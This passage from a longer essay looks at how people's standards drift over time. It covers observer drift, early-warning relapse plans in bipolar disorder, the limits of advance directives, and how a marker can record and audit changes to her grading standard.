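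Knowing who will check can change the standard that people apply. Romanczyk, Kent and colleagues (1973), in *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data*, had two assessors, each using a slightly different version of the code, check the same observers. When the observers knew which assessor was checking them, they agreed more with that assessor than with the other. This is a problem for anyone who asks a friend for an honest opinion after finding out what the friend wants to see, though it isn't a slow drift.

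In a review titled *Artifact, Bias, and Complexity of Assessment*, Kazdin (1977) listed observer drift among the influences that can make agreement between observers misleading. Ellgring (1978) gave the example of astronomers who agreed that they could see channels on Mars, although there were none.

The experiments lasted days or weeks, and none involved people judging themselves, but they suggest whom to ask about a gradual change. A husband who lives with his wife's failing memory may adjust to it as she does. Her sister, who visits for a few days each Christmas, has a better chance of comparing this year with the last, but she may miss a problem that the wife can hide for that long. It is probably better to ask the husband and the sister separately, before they have discussed it.

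### Signs written down while well

People can also decide in advance what will count as a warning and what they will do about it. This is useful when an illness affects judgement, because they don't have to decide whether anything is wrong while their judgement is impaired. People with bipolar disorder, for example, can make these decisions during the long periods of good health between episodes of mania and depression.

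*Randomised controlled trial of efficacy of teaching patients with bipolar disorder* (Perry, Tarrier and colleagues, 1999) tested this with 69 patients who had recently relapsed. One group received ordinary care. The other also had 7 to 12 sessions with a psychologist. In these sessions, patients worked out their own early signs of relapse, much as pilots learn their own symptoms in hypoxia training, and planned how to get treatment quickly.

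The results for mania were good. A quarter of the patients receiving ordinary care had a manic relapse within 17 weeks, while it took 65 weeks for a quarter of the trained patients to have one. Perry and colleagues estimated that the training reduced manic relapses over 18 months by 30 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 52). The trained patients also got on better socially and at work.

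The training did not change the time before the first depressive relapse or the number of depressive relapses. Early signs of depression may be harder to recognise than those of mania. In 1997 Lam and Wong interviewed 40 people with bipolar disorder. A quarter said they couldn't detect a coming depression, while only three said they couldn't detect a coming mania. Sleeping four hours and feeling wonderful is unusual, but the start of a depression may resemble an ordinary bad week. A person who is becoming depressed may also doubt that help is worth seeking.

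The review *Psychosocial treatment and interventions for bipolar disorder* warns that no comparison treatment in trials of this kind is an adequate placebo. Perry's trained patients saw a psychologist more often, and the extra attention might have helped them. But attention alone would probably have helped with depression too, so the difference between the two results is some evidence that the early signs mattered. *Enhanced relapse prevention for bipolar disorder* (Lobban, Gamble and colleagues, 2007) cites a Cochrane review, a systematic summary of trials, which found that such training lengthened the time to the next episode and reduced hospital stays. Ten years later, *Assessing Feasibility and Acceptability of Web-Based Enhanced Relapse Prevention for Bipolar Disorder* still described the training as recommended but poorly put into practice.

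A rule works only if a person can apply it when they need it. "Call the clinic after two nights with less than five hours' sleep" is easier to apply than "call if you feel unusually energetic", because the second depends on what now feels usual. But if their sleep shrinks from seven hours to five and a half over a year, the first rule never applies. Such rules also don't cover signs that the person didn't think to list.

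### When the earlier self may be wrong

In an *advance directive*, a person writes down what others should do if she can no longer decide for herself. Evidence on whether this changes what happens is mixed. In a British trial that Henderson and colleagues published in 2004, some of the 160 people with severe mental illness agreed a crisis plan with their clinical team. Later, 13 per cent of those with a plan had compulsory treatment, compared with 27 per cent of those without one. In a larger trial in 2013, with 569 people, the rates were 18 per cent with a plan and 20 per cent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Staff in the second trial often didn't take full part in making the plans, so its results may be better evidence about poorly made plans than about good ones.

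A directive can go out of date without its author noticing. In 2008 Sharman and colleagues reported on about 400 Americans over 65 who had said which treatments they would want if they became seriously ill. When the researchers asked again a year later, 23 per cent on average had changed their wishes, and about three quarters of those who had changed remembered wanting all along what they wanted now. They would see no reason to rewrite the document. (Goethals and Reckman's students made the same mistake about busing.)

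Even an up-to-date directive may bind a person its author didn't foresee becoming. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who enjoyed painting, music and peanut-butter sandwiches, and whom a medical student had found remarkably happy. Dworkin supposes that years earlier, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness once she had dementia. If she now catches pneumonia, should her doctors let her die?

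Dworkin thinks they should follow the document. In his view, people care about the shape of their whole life as well as pleasant experiences, and Margo made her choice while she could still judge that shape. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected in 1995 that the earlier Margo didn't know what her life with dementia would be like. People often expect an illness to make them more miserable than it does, and the patient has interests now, whether or not she remembers signing the document.

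Dresser's objection seems weaker for bipolar disorder, because the person recovers and can judge the directive afterwards. In a 2021 study by Gergel and colleagues, 82 per cent of 565 people with the condition favoured directives that would let doctors treat them against their wishes during an episode, and many explained that their thinking became distorted when they were ill. Someone who recovers and decides the directive was a mistake can rewrite it before the next episode. Margo won't get that chance, so her doctors have only her earlier approval of the directive and no later judgement that could confirm it.

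### Growth looks like drift too

The same difficulty affects every fixed reference. If a marker re-marks old scripts and her average falls by two marks, she may be exhausted, or she may have learned to recognise essays that students memorised beforehand. She can't tell which from the old marks, and if she always returns to her first standard, she will discard whatever she has learned.

The reference may also have been wrong from the start. Taplin and Reid used codings that two graduate students had prepared by watching the tapes together and settling their disagreements. The two students and a professor also trained observers, and the professor's observers matched the standard less well. Taplin and Reid suggest that he may have conveyed that he expected his observers to get worse. But he may also have taught a slightly different reading of the code, which could have been as good or better.

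One way to tell learning from decline is to ask for something that only learning would produce. A marker who has learned to spot memorised essays can point to the passages that gave them away, and can probably still mark by the old standard if asked. A tired marker may be able to do neither. This test isn't very strong, because people are good at inventing reasons for changes they didn't choose. It would be better evidence if the students she now marks down also did badly in an interview with another examiner, because that result doesn't depend on her opinion.

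Where no such result exists, as with many moral standards, people can at least change the baseline in a way that others can see and undo, as meteorologists do. Every ten years, meteorologists recalculate the normal temperature of a place from the latest 30 years, currently 1991 to 2020, so that people can compare today's weather with conditions they know. The World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations' weather agency, also keeps 1961 to 1990 as a permanent reference for long-term change. If a town warms by 0.03 °C a year, its normal for 1991 to 2020 is 0.9 °C above its normal for 1961 to 1990. A July 0.4 °C warmer than the new normal is therefore 1.3 °C warmer than the old one, and anyone can look up both figures.

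A marker could follow the same practice. When she changes her standard, she writes down the date, the size of the change and the reason, and marks one set of scripts by both standards so that people can convert old marks into new ones. She also keeps a running total of the changes since her first standard. Five changes, each half a mark stricter, may all look reasonable, but together they come to two and a half marks. She can decide beforehand to call in an outside examiner if the total reaches two marks, much as the smoke-detector standard limits the total compensation as well as its speed.

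The timing of a review matters too. If she reviews her standard every August, she can consider the reasons for changing it without a particular student's result in mind. If she reviews it whenever a script falls just short, she is like Gandhi deciding whether to take the sixth pill. The exception is a reference that turns out to be dangerous, such as a medicine dose that somebody copied down wrongly. Whoever uses it should correct it at once and have somebody else check the correction afterwards.

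The outside examiner may have drifted as well, and no procedure removes that possibility completely. But the four kinds of check tend to miss different things, so two different ones usually protect her better than the same one twice:

| What stays fixed | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| An outside measurement | Changes that don't affect the instrument | Errors that the instruments share |
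| A record | Change since the record began | Changes in anything the record left out |
| Another judge | Changes that the judge hasn't shared | Two people drifting together |
| An earlier rule | Signs that the person listed while well | Unlisted signs, and slow changes that stay within the limit |
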